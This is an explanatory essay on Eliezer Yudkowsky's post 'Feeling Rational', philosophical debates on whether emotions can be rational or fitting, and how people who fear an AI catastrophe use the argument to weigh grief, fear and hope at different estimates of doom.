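# Yudkowsky's "Feeling Rational" and emotional responses to AI risk

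## The argument of "Feeling Rational"

In "Feeling Rational", a short blog post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on human reasoning and artificial intelligence, argues that an emotion is irrational only when it rests on a mistaken belief or bad reasoning, so a person can feel strongly and still think well. The post came out on 26 April 2007, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Feeling Rational*, a later repost for group discussion. Yudkowsky was then writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His posts later moved to LessWrong, the community site he started in 2009. Those from 2006 to 2009, which readers call the Sequences, became an ebook in 2015. *Rationality*, Bensinger's wiki entry on the ebook, describes it as a long introduction to the ideas behind LessWrong and much of the effective altruism movement.

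"Feeling Rational" makes an argument about any emotion based on a belief, and does not mention AI. Readers applied the argument to AI risk, which here means the risk that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Many people who worry about AI risk state a P(doom), their own estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe. By 2007, Yudkowsky had already written about how people misjudge disasters on that scale, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), while working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The argument of "Feeling Rational" does not depend on that work.

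### From belief to feeling

Yudkowsky argues against the popular idea that rationality opposes all emotion, joy as much as sadness. Mr. Spock, the *Star Trek* officer who stays calm in every crisis, is the usual example of this idea. In *Generalized Hangriness*, a later LessWrong post, johnswentworth complains that people still hear "rationalism" and think "Spock".

Yudkowsky begins, half-jokingly, by reporting that he can't find any theorem of probability theory that obliges him to look "ice-cold and expressionless". Probability theory covers how confident to be in one claim given confidence in others, and how far to shift when evidence comes in, but not how to feel about the result. Two people could assign the same probability to the same disaster, one weeping and the other yawning, without either breaking a rule of probability. No theorem requires weeping either, so the observation removes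 one reason for thinking emotion irrational but does not yet show that any emotion is rational.

Yudkowsky suspects that the opposition between emotion and rationality feels natural because people confuse it with psychology's distinction between System 1 (fast, perceptual judgment) and System 2 (slow, deliberate judgment). But fast judgments can be right, as when a driver brakes before she has consciously registered the child in the road. Slow ones can be wrong, as when a man spends a month building a spreadsheet to justify a house he can't afford. Emotion can also follow slow judgment. Someone might come to dread an illness only after a week of careful reading about it.

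Yudkowsky also holds that rationality and feeling are related, because our emotions arise from our models of reality. People are happy because they think something good has happened, and if they are wrong about that, something has gone wrong with the happiness too. Rationality starts from the question of how the world is and then, in his phrase, "spreads virally" to every other thought that depends on the answer. Emotions depend on the answer, so the standard for beliefs also applies to them.

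Yudkowsky first says an emotion is "not rational" when it rests on a false belief, then corrects this to when it arises from "mistake-producing epistemic conduct", meaning ways of thinking that tend to end in error. An emotion is rational if it arises from correct beliefs or from thinking that tends toward truth. This is a standard of what he calls epistemic rationality, which *What Do I Mean By "Rationality"?* defines as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs. The same essay defines instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values. The definition of a rational emotion therefore doesn't depend on whether the emotion benefits the person who has it, and a LessWrong reply titled *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* disputes that definition.

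The "or rather" in Yudkowsky's definition marks a correction from false beliefs to badly formed ones, which are not the same. Yudkowsky (2006) had already published this definition in *Why Truth?*, where a commenter, royf, gave an example that separates the two. A piece of iron has approached your face 107 times and has always been cool. On the 108th approach it is hot. Your belief that it was cool followed from everything you had seen, but it was false. Your calm was therefore irrational if rational emotion requires true belief, but not if it requires only good thinking. Yudkowsky's correction suggests that he cares more about the thinking, yet his own examples all depend on whether the belief is true, and he doesn't discuss well-formed beliefs that are false or badly formed ones that are true. The distinction matters for anything as uncertain as AI risk, where people have to feel one way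 or another long before anyone learns who was right.

### Iron, dream and goblin

Yudkowsky uses the example of an approaching iron. If you believe the iron is hot and it is cool, "the Way opposes your fear", and if you believe it is cool and it is hot, "the Way opposes your calm". (The Way is his name for the discipline of thinking truly.) Most people would readily accept the point about fear. The point about calm is more useful, because people don't usually ask whether calm is justified. Yudkowsky counts it as an advantage of his definition that it lets us treat calm as one more emotional state instead of "a privileged default". A person who feels relaxed about AI because he has never looked into it can't cite his calm as a sign of good judgment, and a frightened person can't cite her fear as one either. Both have to check whether the facts about AI justify what they feel.

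The dream example makes a different point, that a pleasant feeling can be irrational and a painful one rational. Yudkowsky imagines being happy because he believes his dead brother has been discovered alive, then waking up, realizing it was a dream, and being sad. Nobody can reason him out of that sadness by finding an error in it, because there isn't one. The example was personal, since Yudkowsky's younger brother Yehuda had died in 2004.

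The dream is also an unusually simple example, because the loss has already happened and waking up immediately settles whether it was real. Neither is true of a catastrophe that might happen, so the example shows that grief can be rational but not how much grief a given probability of catastrophe would justify.

Yudkowsky uses the example of a goblin who lives in your closet and ties your shoelaces together to separate two states of mind that usually occur together, believing in the goblin and being angry at him. The belief is about the world, since shoes are real and anything that can tie their laces must be real too. The anger is something more than a belief about the world. A Buddhist or a very phlegmatic person might find the laces knotted without getting angry, and would still expect to find them knotted the next time. So being angry should not change what you predict. The prediction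 does bear on the anger, though, because you are angry only if you think a goblin tied the laces, and without a goblin there is nothing for the anger to be about.

The goblin example adds that beliefs may legitimately shape feelings, but feelings should not shape beliefs about whatever is in the closet. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Feeling Rational* limits this rule to events "that do not depend causally on your emotions". An anxious man should consider his anxiety when predicting whether he will sleep tonight, because it partly determines the outcome, but it has no effect on whether his laces are knotted. Similarly, a feeling of doom is no evidence that doom is likely, though it may be decent evidence about how next week will go for the person who has it.

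Yudkowsky concedes that thinking this clearly "may take some effort". He describes how feelings and beliefs ought to relate and does not say how often people achieve this.

### Two maxims and a prediction

Yudkowsky ties the argument together with a line from the fantasy novelist P. C. Hodgell: "That which can be destroyed by the truth should be." Applied to emotions, it tests whether a feeling survives once the person knows the relevant facts. The dreamer's happiness fails the test as soon as he wakes, while his sadness passes the test because "there is no truth which destroys it".

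Someone who lived by Hodgell's maxim alone might discard every feeling that failed its test and never be encouraged to keep the rest. Yudkowsky says he came to add a second maxim: "That which the truth nourishes should thrive." By this maxim, it is no cause for alarm when some feelings grow as a person learns more. Yudkowsky says he no longer wonders whether he is entitled to be happy when something good happens, and he does not look for "fake consolations and false silver linings" when something terrible happens.

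Yudkowsky also predicts that more accurate beliefs about the world can either weaken or strengthen feelings, depending on what the person was getting wrong. He observes that people sometimes escape a strong feeling by denying the facts that would produce it. People who train themselves to stop doing this should expect to feel more, while someone whose fear rested on an exaggeration should expect to feel less. The mechanism is plausible, but Yudkowsky offers no evidence for it beyond his own experience, and this psychological claim could be false even if his definition of rational emotion is a good one.

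### A permission or a duty

The two sentences about the iron in "Feeling Rational" come from Yudkowsky's *Twelve Virtues of Rationality*, a 2006 text in the style of a martial arts manual, where they illustrate the second virtue, relinquishment. The wording there is identical, and Hodgell's line appears a little above them. In November 2006 Yudkowsky quoted the iron passage in *Why Truth?*, next to his definition of rational emotion and his remarks on fast and slow judgment. The earlier text of *Why Truth?* includes all of this material, but the revised version omits it. The material now appears in "Feeling Rational", so Yudkowsky or an editor probably moved it there later.

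In the *Twelve Virtues*, just before the passage about the iron, Yudkowsky tells the reader to relinquish any emotion that rests on a mistaken belief and to "seek to feel fully that emotion which fits the facts". Just after the passage, he adds, "Evaluate your beliefs first and then arrive at your emotions." "Feeling Rational", the 2007 post, omits these instructions, and its tone is quite different. In it, Yudkowsky recalls that as a young man he was never certain about strong feeling, "whether it was allowed, whether it was proper". He has noticed the same doubt in people with no interest in rationality. He answers that "there's nothing wrong with feeling strongly".

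So the *Twelve Virtues* sets something like a duty to seek the emotion that fits the facts and to feel it fully, while "Feeling Rational" mostly grants a permission to feel it. In most cases the two texts lead to the same judgment. Under both, it is reasonable to fear a hot iron but not a cool one. They differ about a person who knows the iron is hot and stays calm. If the fitting emotion is only permitted, his calm is acceptable, like that of the phlegmatic owner of the knotted shoelaces, who isn't angry and hasn't got anything wrong. If it is a duty, he is falling short.

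Yudkowsky never quite settles whether feeling is required or merely allowed. Even in the 2007 post, the "should" in "should thrive" suggests a duty. So does his objection in *Why Truth?* that Spock stays calm "even when wildly inappropriate". He also finds it absurd that Spock would give the ship a 2.234% chance of surviving a black hole, but he lists the calm as a separate fault. It is hard to see why calm would be a fault if feeling were merely allowed.

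However, he distrusts duties of this kind. In the *Twelve Virtues* itself he warns readers against telling themselves "It is my duty to be rational", because they will entrench whatever mistaken idea of rationality they already hold. In *Why Truth?* he adds that rationality as a moral duty becomes as arbitrary as a tribal custom, and that people then reach wrong answers and protest that they behaved correctly. A duty to feel seems open to the same abuse. In a circle of people worried about AI, for example, looking stricken could become the way to show that one has understood the arguments.

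Later readers have sometimes turned the permission into a rule. The LessWrong Wiki's *Emotion* page quotes the passage from the *Twelve Virtues*, then says that an emotion appropriate to the situation "should be embraced" and an inappropriate one should be suppressed. Suppression means trying to stop feeling or showing an emotion that has already arisen. Yudkowsky does not recommend this in either text, and instead recommends correcting the belief and letting the feeling follow.

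For people with a high P(doom), it matters a great deal whether the argument permits grief or requires it. Suppose two colleagues both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and one grieves while the other sleeps soundly and enjoys her weekends. If the argument only permits grief, neither colleague has to justify their feelings, and the argument is compatible with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2025 about staying sane while expecting the worst. If it requires grief, the second colleague ought to change how she feels. Evidence that prolonged grief harms people would count heavily against a duty to seek grief out and feel it fully, but not against a permission, which anyone may decline to use.

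## Three standards for judging an emotion: accuracy, fit and usefulness

People who call an emotion irrational may mean that it rests on a bad belief, that it doesn't fit its object, or that it does the person no good. A student who panics because she misread the exam timetable has a false belief. A student who is terrified of a house spider he knows can't hurt him has no false belief, but his fear doesn't fit its object. And a student can be right to fear a hard exam but too frightened to revise for it. Yudkowsky's definition is about the belief. Much of the criticism of "Feeling Rational" comes from readers who think fit or usefulness matters at least as much.

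### Hume on unreasonable passions

More than 250 years before Yudkowsky, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that a passion can be unreasonable in only two senses (*Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*). The first is when the passion is based on a belief in something that doesn't exist, such as anger at a shoelace-tying goblin. The second is when the person acting on it chooses means that won't achieve the end, such as running for the lift to escape a fire.

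Hume is stricter than Yudkowsky. When a passion rests on a false judgment, Hume calls only the judgment unreasonable. He holds that a passion can't be false because it doesn't represent anything. His anger, he writes, no more refers to another object than his being thirsty does, or his being "more than five foot high".

A commenter on "Feeling Rational" used a faucet to make much the same objection. Someone turns the right-hand knob, wrongly expecting cold water, and gets hot. Nobody would call the hot water irrational because a mistake caused it, and the commenter saw no more reason to say that of an emotion. The comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because the water stays hot after the person learns which knob is which, whereas anger at the goblin usually fades along with the belief in him.

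Hume's remark about means is a different objection from the complaint that an emotion does no good. The man running for the lift has chosen badly, but his fear was useful because it got him out of his chair. A woman who fears burglars might lock her door and still lie awake until four. Locking the door was a sensible means to her end, so Hume's remark doesn't count against her fear, even though the fear keeps her awake.

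Hume says that when a passion involves neither mistake, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn it", and he applies this even to someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger. A person who expects an AI catastrophe and feels nothing would therefore not be unreasonable by Hume's standard. But Hume and Yudkowsky both hold that calm is a feeling like any other. Hume observes that because reasoning rarely produces a noticeable emotion, people who judge by appearances mistake any calm passion for reason.

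### Fit and the moralistic fallacy

Many later philosophers reject Hume's claim that passions represent nothing. In their view, fear presents its object as dangerous, and envy presents a rival as having something good that the envious person lacks. An emotion is fitting when it presents its object correctly, whether or not it is wise or kind to have it. (Some philosophers keep the idea of fit but deny that it is a matter of representation.)

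An emotion can fit its object even when it rests on a false belief. Suppose a hiker fears a farm dog because of a rumour that it has rabies. The rumour is false, but her fear fits because the dog does bite strangers.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson made this standard central to the philosophy of emotion with a 2000 paper that Yao calls "now-canonical". They warned moral philosophers against the "moralistic fallacy" of inferring that an emotion misrepresents its object because it would be wrong to feel it. It may be mean to envy a friend's good luck, but the luck can still be enviable. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke, which may be funny even if there are moral reasons not to laugh at it.

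People can make the same mistake with usefulness as with morality. Suppose an eccentric offers you $1,000 to be afraid of a kitten. You now have a good reason to want to be afraid, and perhaps to try to become afraid. But you have no reason to keep the kitten away from your children, because the money doesn't make it dangerous. Similarly, if fear would make you freeze in front of a bear, you have reason to wish you weren't afraid, but the bear is just as dangerous. Dread of AI might make a researcher more productive or ruin her work, but neither effect would be evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

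It is harder to say in general which reasons bear on fit. *The Strike of the Demon* (2004) raises this problem for philosophers who define values by fitting attitudes. On their view, to be admirable is to be someone it is fitting to admire. They can't then say that the reasons bearing on fit are the ones that show the person is admirable, because that would be circular. Fear is an easier case, because we can describe danger as the likelihood and severity of harm, without mentioning fear.

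### Hard cases for Yudkowsky's definition

If an iron was cool the first 107 times it approached a person, that person can reasonably feel safe the 108th time, even though the iron is now hot. A lucky guess is a harder case for Yudkowsky's definition. A passenger reads in her horoscope that her flight is doomed, and the plane does have a failing engine. By his definition, her fear is both rational, because her belief is correct, and irrational, because the belief came from a horoscope.

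The contradiction goes away if "rational" describes only the thinking behind an emotion, and "fitting" describes whether the emotion matches the facts. Feeling safe near the hot iron is then rational but doesn't fit, and the passenger's fear fits but isn't rational. Yudkowsky could accept this without changing his view much, since his own correction already puts more weight on the thinking. With this distinction, the outcome of AI development also wouldn't settle who felt rationally about it. If no catastrophe comes, it won't follow that the frightened people reasoned badly. Their fear may even have been fitting, because a real one-in-ten chance of disaster is dangerous even if the disaster never happens.

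A visitor standing on a tower's glass floor can know that it would hold a truck and still shake with fear. Hume wrote that once we see a supposition is false, our passions yield "without any opposition", which would rule this out. Jones (2012), in *Response to Nancy Daukas*, calls such feelings recalcitrant, meaning that they conflict with the person's own judgment of the situation. They range from phobias to anger that lingers after we realize it rested on a mistake.

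Yudkowsky's definition misses what is wrong with the visitor's fear of the glass floor. Her fear doesn't rest on a mistaken belief or bad reasoning, so his definition doesn't class it as irrational. It still doesn't fit her situation, because the floor isn't dangerous. Philosophers who think of emotions as a kind of perception would compare her fear to an optical illusion, which persists even when the viewer knows how it works. On that view, her fear is inaccurate but she isn't being unreasonable. Yudkowsky's usual remedy, correcting the belief and letting the feeling follow, doesn't help her because she has no mistaken belief to correct.

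Sometimes, though, the judgment should change instead of the feeling. Jones points out that because emotions are recalcitrant, they can correct a poor judgment. Someone who has decided that a new business partner is honest but still feels uneasy may have noticed something he hasn't yet put into words, so he has good reason to recheck the accounts. The visitor to the tower gains nothing by rechecking whether it is safe, because her fear responds to the drop, which the engineers already knew about.

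Two people can also share a belief and feel differently about it. One commenter on "Feeling Rational" objected that learning your dead brother is alive won't necessarily make you happy, since he might be a serial killer who has escaped from prison. Feelings depend on what a person cares about as well as what she believes, but Yudkowsky's definition tests only the belief, so both people's feelings pass.

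By the standard of fit, the unmoved person gets something wrong if he feels safe while standing next to something he knows to be deadly, because the feeling presents the thing as safe. If he simply has no fear, he has no feeling that could misrepresent anything. Fit is a test for the emotions people have, and requiring them to have every emotion that would fit seems a further step. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related point about virtue, that good people won't fear everything fearsome, even though the things they don't fear are still fearsome. This distinction helps settle whether Yudkowsky's argument permits strong feeling or requires it. His remark that calm is an emotional state gives him grounds to criticise a false sense of security, but not a lack of dread.

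An emotion can come from a correct belief and still be too strong. If a man correctly believes he has lost five dollars and despairs for a month, nothing in Yudkowsky's definition counts against his despair. Philosophers who use the idea of fit usually add a condition of proportion, so that the strength of a fitting emotion has to match the degree to which its object deserves it. By that standard, the man's despair is unfitting because it is too strong for the loss of five dollars.

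Proportion works well as a standard for everyday losses but gives strange results for enormous ones. If fear should grow in step with the number of deaths and their probability, then a 1% chance of human extinction calls for tens of millions of times as much fear as one certain death. Nobody can feel that much fear, and it isn't obvious that failing to is a mistake. We can still say that someone who is more upset about a parking fine than about a serious chance of extinction has the two in the wrong order, but it is much harder to say how upset they should be about extinction.

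It is even harder to judge how long an emotion should last. Jones's anger has plainly outlasted its reason, but grief often fades while its reason remains. A brother who died twenty years ago is still dead, and his death is still a loss. Most people's grief fades anyway, and few of us would say they had gone wrong. Perhaps how long grief fits depends on more than the loss, such as how the mourner's life has since changed. Or perhaps the grief would still fit, but people are entitled to let go of it because they have lives to lead. "Feeling Rational" doesn't help to choose between these answers.

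### The charge of a type error

*Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* rejects the definition altogether. The post praises Yudkowsky's remark that no theorem of probability obliges him to look expressionless, but objects that no theorem shows you should feel sad when your expected utility falls, either. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.) The post argues that epistemic rationality is a property of beliefs, so applying it to emotions is a type error, a programmer's term for using an operation on the wrong kind of thing. That leaves only instrumental rationality, and by that standard the best emotion to have isn't always the one your beliefs would naturally produce.

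The post's only example is about AI. Sadness about a high P(doom) can make you less productive at reducing the risk, and can give you an incentive to deceive yourself into a lower estimate. Someone might start with a well-founded belief, feel the sadness that seems to follow from it, and end up working less effectively and believing something less accurate.

The argument proceeds by elimination, but it leaves out fit. Probability theory doesn't cover emotions, but it doesn't follow that we can judge them only by their results. *The Rationalities of Emotion* (2016) argues that emotions can be rational instrumentally, epistemically, and also in themselves, by a standard based on what an emotion is. For instance, one might say that fear is a response to danger, so a fear of kittens is unfitting even if someone pays you to feel it.

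One commenter on the post argues that instrumental rationality is about actions and "we can't decide what emotions to have", so it is even less suited to judging emotions. Another answers that emotions are features of the world like any other, which we can influence even if we can't edit them directly. The response was that we can do so only to a very low degree, and only through what we want or believe. Readers will differ about how low, but people can at least choose whether to read predictions of disaster before going to sleep.

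Another commenter thinks that the post and Yudkowsky disagree about little except the word "rational". We already call beliefs rational when they obey the laws of good thinking, and Yudkowsky also applies the word to the emotions such beliefs cause. The commenter has some sympathy for reserving the word for the laws themselves, but notes that anyone who did so would also have to stop calling emotions instrumentally rational, since nobody calls a helpful state of the world rational just because it helps. The commenter seems right about the type error, but that doesn't settle the example of sadness about AI, because whether to try to be less sad is a practical question however one uses the word.

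One commenter reverses the post's example. If you avoid thinking about how high P(doom) is because, at the back of your mind, you don't want to be sad, the commenter says, you will end up working on things that don't reduce it. The post warns that sadness tempts people to deceive themselves, and the commenter warns that avoiding sadness does, but both describe someone who expects the truth to hurt and looks away from it. That person can remove the temptation by becoming less hurt by the truth, which the post favours, or more willing to be hurt, which Yudkowsky favours. The definition of a rational emotion doesn't settle which works better.

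An earlier LessWrong post, *Rational feelings*, tried to account for both kinds of rationality. Its example is someone who feels happy after losing a job, despite knowing that the loss is bad. The post compares asking whether a bare experience is rational to asking "how ethical a shade of purple is". You can instead treat the happiness as a behaviour and ask whether it serves the person's values, which it probably does. You can also treat it as a statement that those values are being served, which is false here. But a feeling is a behaviour only so far as the person controls it. If a stranger injects someone with dopamine at a funeral, the person injected hasn't made an irrational choice. A feeling is also a statement only under some interpretation, and the happiness might instead mean that there is nothing to be done and the person can relax.

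The post's advice is to separate a feeling from its message. A student worried about failing can acknowledge the worry, start studying, and then try to set it aside for a while. In the comments, one reader was sure that his feelings biased his thoughts whether or not he disowned them, and he saw no evidence that he could change those feelings much without deceiving himself. Others disagreed about whether negative emotions are still useful once they have alerted someone to a problem. One held that they give no new information after that point, and that they suit short emergencies but not long projects. Another replied that unhappiness about his long-term situation motivated him by giving him a reason to plan. Someone answered that planning isn't the same as acting consistently, since people often don't carry out their plans.

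### Bias and resilience

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's co-blogger, raised a more cautious doubt in the original comments. He agreed that strong emotions can be very appropriate, but saw wisdom in the common expectation that "bias is correlated with strength of emotions". He wanted better cues for telling more biased emotions from less biased ones.

Hanson's point is compatible with Yudkowsky's definition but limits its use. Suppose a stranger tells you, in tears, that AI will kill everyone. Her tears may be entirely rational by Yudkowsky's standard, but you can't see her reasoning. If Hanson is right about the correlation, you should be a little more wary of her conclusion than if she had spoken calmly, and so should she. This doesn't refute her conclusion, since a correlation allows for many people who are both distraught and correct.

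Yudkowsky came closest to this subject in a reply to another commenter, whom he addressed as Stephan. He distinguished emotion's role in perception from its role in motivation. An emotion may be part of how a person perceives what is true, but as a motive it should have no effect on what she believes. He added that the roles remain distinct even if the same emotion plays both. He also answered a complaint that brain research shows emotion at work in every judgment, so rationality can't begin with a neutral look at the world. He said he was deriving a standard, not describing the order in which the brain does things. That is a fair answer to the complaint, but it doesn't resolve Hanson's doubt about how well people keep the roles apart in practice.

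In a later LessWrong reading group, one reader disagreed with "Feeling Rational", arguing that we shouldn't necessarily be unhappy because something bad has happened. He wrote that we must learn to be resilient and sometimes put certain facts out of mind until we need them, or they will severely depress us. Another reader warned that this leads, at the extreme, to sociopathy. The second reader argued that people who suppress bad feelings about bad things will eventually stop caring whether those things happen, because the strength of their emotional bond to a goal keeps the goal stable.

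Neither offered evidence, and resilience covers several habits. A doctor can stop weeping over each patient and still want them to live. Putting facts out of mind until they are needed is riskier, because the person has to remember them to know when they are needed.

At a conference panel on death, Yudkowsky had spoken of his brother's funeral and said, "It's alright to be angry; it's alright not to be comforted." His words gave permission, but a third reader heard in them an encouragement to suffer more than necessary. When their own mother died, the reader had felt guilty for not feeling the loss in their gut, as though the missing grief were an inaccuracy. They had since concluded that they could believe the truth about her death, and never be reconciled to it, without feeling it viscerally. They wrote that feeling it would be useful only to someone with false beliefs about death, and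 "otherwise, it's just torture". By the standard of fit, the guilt was misplaced, since a grief that isn't there can't misrepresent anyone. The reader also seems to be a counterexample to the warning about ceasing to care, though this is only one self-reported case. They asked people to distinguish seeking comfort, which is acceptable, from seeking it in false beliefs, which isn't.

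## Applying the argument to grief and fear about AI

"Feeling Rational" is about emotions in general, but people who expect an AI catastrophe can use it to defend their grief and fear. Their defence needs four premises:

1. AI may well destroy what people value.
2. People who believe this have reasoned well.
3. Grief and fear fit such a prospect.
4. Nobody needs to suppress an emotion that fits.

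Yudkowsky's definition of a rational emotion supplies the requirement of good reasoning but not the one about fit.

### Doubts about the belief

Thoughtful people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruben Bloom (2025), a member of the team behind LessWrong, guesses at humanity's odds of survival: "3% chance? 5%?" The AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds also finds the situation very scary, but he expects at least some of the work on it to help. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) includes his post in a collection for readers distressed about AI. (The alignment problem is how to make advanced AI act on human values.) In June 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who develops psychological self-help tools, told the podcast host Rodriguez (2026) that anyone certain of doom is overconfident.

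Bloom isn't certain, so he could agree with Greenberg. Some of his commenters disagreed more sharply. One put the chance of catastrophe above 99%. This commenter expected AI research to continue by default until it produces a superintelligence that wipes out humanity, and found it very hard to imagine what would stop that. Another couldn't understand any estimate above 80% for an event with no precedent, no physical law to predict it and nothing close to a consensus.

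These people had read many of the same arguments, so it is hard to believe that all of them reasoned well. Bloom also gives a reason to distrust high estimates, including his own. He feels tempted to raise his P(doom) because uncertainty is hard to bear, and because bad news might hurt less if he had no hope left. He adds that depression seems to make every prediction gloomier. Anyone who cites their P(doom) to defend their grief should therefore check that the grief didn't raise the estimate.

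Disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe weakens the case for grief much more than the case for fear. Someone who lowers their estimate from 90% to 10% still has reason to be afraid, because they still believe that everyone they love is in serious danger.

### P(doom) at 5%, 50% and 95%

According to a post by Justis that Scammell and DivineMango include on their list, about 1% of people die in car crashes and about 14% die of cancer. A mother who puts P(doom) at 5% therefore thinks AI is five times as likely to kill her daughter as a car crash is, and about a third as likely as cancer. Some fear clearly fits a risk of that size. But most parents aren't afraid of cancer on an ordinary day, and we don't think they misunderstand the statistics. The comparison is incomplete because cancer usually comes late in life and doesn't kill everyone else too. A 5% chance of extinction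 is much worse than a 5% chance of one death, even if it is no more likely to kill her daughter.

At 50%, she can no longer treat the catastrophe as an unlikely interruption to her plans. She might reasonably wonder whether to save for her daughter's education or take her travelling now. *dying with whimsy*, which puts the odds of doom at "50:50", is sympathetic to people who despair but advises them to "just get over it", partly because most of what happens is out of any ordinary person's control. Lack of control is a good reason to think that fear won't help, but it doesn't show that the fear is unfitting, because the danger is just as large.

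At 95%, her situation resembles the one Bloom describes, in which everyone he loves has a terminal illness and an experimental treatment might just work. Fear still fits, and so does something closer to mourning. Despair is harder to defend because it treats disaster as certain, and she thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding it. That chance is easy to forget, as one commenter on Bloom's guide showed by estimating the risk at 90–95% but saying that odds of nine to one feel very like "that's what's happening".

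Grief is harder to justify than fear at any of these probabilities. Fear can be warranted even if the danger never happens, but to grieve is to see something as lost. If the mother grieves for her daughter when the risk is 5%, in nineteen cases out of twenty she is grieving for someone who will be fine. Even when the risk is 95%, her daughter is still alive while she grieves.

She may already have lost something, though. She used to count on seeing her daughter grow up, and at 50% odds she no longer can. That loss has happened, whatever AI does later, and grief can be a fitting response to it.

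Bloom had expected technology to let people live for thousands of years, and he mourns that future. A commenter on his guide asked whether it had ever been likely. If catastrophe was always the default outcome, "the future we grieve for" was only a mirage. Bloom replied that his earlier hope had been justified, though not obviously so, since there had seemed to be much more time to solve the problem. But his grief may be reasonable even if that future was never likely. Couples often grieve when they learn that they can't have children, and we don't tell them their grief is mistaken just because the children were never going to exist.

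Hope can pass the same tests as grief. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, the mother has an equal chance of avoiding it, and advanced AI might cure diseases that would otherwise kill her daughter. If grief is reasonable because a terrible outcome is likely enough, hope is reasonable because a good outcome is too, so grief isn't the only honest response.

Fear can't scale with P(doom) any more than it can scale with the number of lives at stake. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths and a 95% chance means 7.6 billion, but the mother can't feel nineteen times as much fear at 95% as at 5%. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares a person's mood to a "grim-o-meter" with seven settings, or perhaps twelve. If twelve settings had to cover eight billion deaths in equal steps, each would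 stand for about 670 million people, and her daughter's death would be too small to move the meter.

If each setting instead stood for ten times as many deaths as the one below it, ten settings would cover the whole world, but her daughter's death would be on the lowest. Going from a 5% to a 95% chance of extinction would raise the reading by little more than one setting. No parent's feelings follow this scale, and few parents would want them to. So the third premise can be true only in a modest sense. Fear and grief can be the right kinds of feeling about extinction, but no amount of them matches it.

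### Who cites "Feeling Rational"

Few writers seem to cite the post explicitly in defence of grief or fear about AI. Scammell and DivineMango are a clear example. They recommend "Feeling Rational" to readers who want to accept sorrow and fear, quote its closing passage, and describe negative emotions as a rational as well as natural response. But they don't argue for this view or ask everyone to adopt it. They say there is no right way to respond emotionally, and their list includes posts with the opposite advice.

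One of those is by TurnTrout, an AI researcher who wants people to separate their feelings from the probability of doom. He asks where to find the "ideal-agency theorem which says I must be downtrodden and glum". Yudkowsky similarly remarks that no theorem obliges him to look expressionless, but TurnTrout uses the point to defend cheerfulness. Both are right that no theorem requires these things, so neither remark settles how anyone should feel. *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* also names Yudkowsky's post and discusses AI, but only to accuse him of a type error and warn that sadness can backfire.

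Other writers share the principle without naming the post. johnswentworth holds that emotions make claims, which can be true or false. He also says he knows of no source that directly describes the attitude to emotions that rationalists usually endorse, which suggests that "Feeling Rational" isn't the standard reference even on LessWrong.

In *Musk's non-missing mood*, Muehlhauser (2021) uses the link between belief and feeling to test sincerity. He had met machine-learning researchers who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 5%, 15% or even 40%, but many of them didn't seem upset and weren't doing anything about it. He calls this a "missing mood", borrowing the phrase from the economist Bryan Caplan. Elon Musk, by contrast, stared at the table and looked dejected when a podcaster asked him about AI, and Muehlhauser believed that Musk meant what he said. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief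 executive, also described a "missing mood" about AI in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca. He thought it was missing even without considering the risk of losing control of AI, because the companies expect to make all intellectual work economically redundant.

The missing mood is weak evidence of insincerity. One of Muehlhauser's commenters pointed out that people face a similar or greater chance of cancer, for themselves or someone they love, without visible distress. Another suggested that people have a fairly fixed level of anxiety and return to it within months of even terrible news. Whether the researchers act on their belief is a better test, which Muehlhauser also mentions. If someone claims to believe there is a 40% chance of catastrophe but hasn't changed any plans, that is a stronger reason to doubt their sincerity than the fact that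 they sleep well.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller applies the principle to anger. A forum user, tcelferact, had asked people not to make a stressful subject more stressful than necessary. Miller replied that if the AI industry is imposing outrageous risks on everyone, moral outrage is "a perfectly appropriate response", but he warned that it can also encourage tribalism and violence and get in the way of objective analysis. Unlike grief and fear, outrage requires the premise that somebody is to blame. Miller also put despair among the least useful emotions, but that is a judgement about its effects, not about whether it is warranted.

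### Making room for the feeling

Bloom doesn't mention "Feeling Rational" either, but his guide gives the fullest version of the essay's principle for people worried about AI. In his view, you can legitimately change an emotion in two ways, by making your beliefs truer or by changing reality. A frightened person might study the arguments and find that the risk is smaller than she thought, or she might campaign for safety rules. It would not be legitimate for her to tell herself that somebody clever must be handling the problem, or to direct her attention elsewhere if that makes her worse at dealing with the cause of her fear.

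The rule about attention goes beyond Yudkowsky's definition. Bloom asks whether someone who believes in doom but never thinks about it is any better off than someone who doesn't believe in it. He accepts some distractions, such as gratitude journals, which put good things alongside the bad ones, but not addictive video games. Some habits can be hard to classify. A researcher who plays games every evening might think more clearly the next morning, and that would be fine by Bloom's own test. In a companion post reviewing other people's advice, he says it is good to put feelings about doom aside for a while but bad to avoid them in general.

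Many unpleasant feelings will remain after someone has done all this, and Bloom advises accepting them. He means letting them be present without fighting them, which doesn't require approving of whatever caused them. He adapts the idea from several kinds of therapy. He finds that he is less effective when he is desperate to escape a feeling, and that dread is more likely to fade into the background when he stops resisting it. In the meantime he enjoys good meals and time with his child, since people can feel several things at once.

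Bloom also says that an emotion can mislead someone whose beliefs are correct. Suppose you are angry with a colleague who did steal your lunch. If he is 80 and has dementia, shouting at him will achieve nothing. Bloom judges emotions partly by what they lead people to do, which Yudkowsky's definition leaves out.

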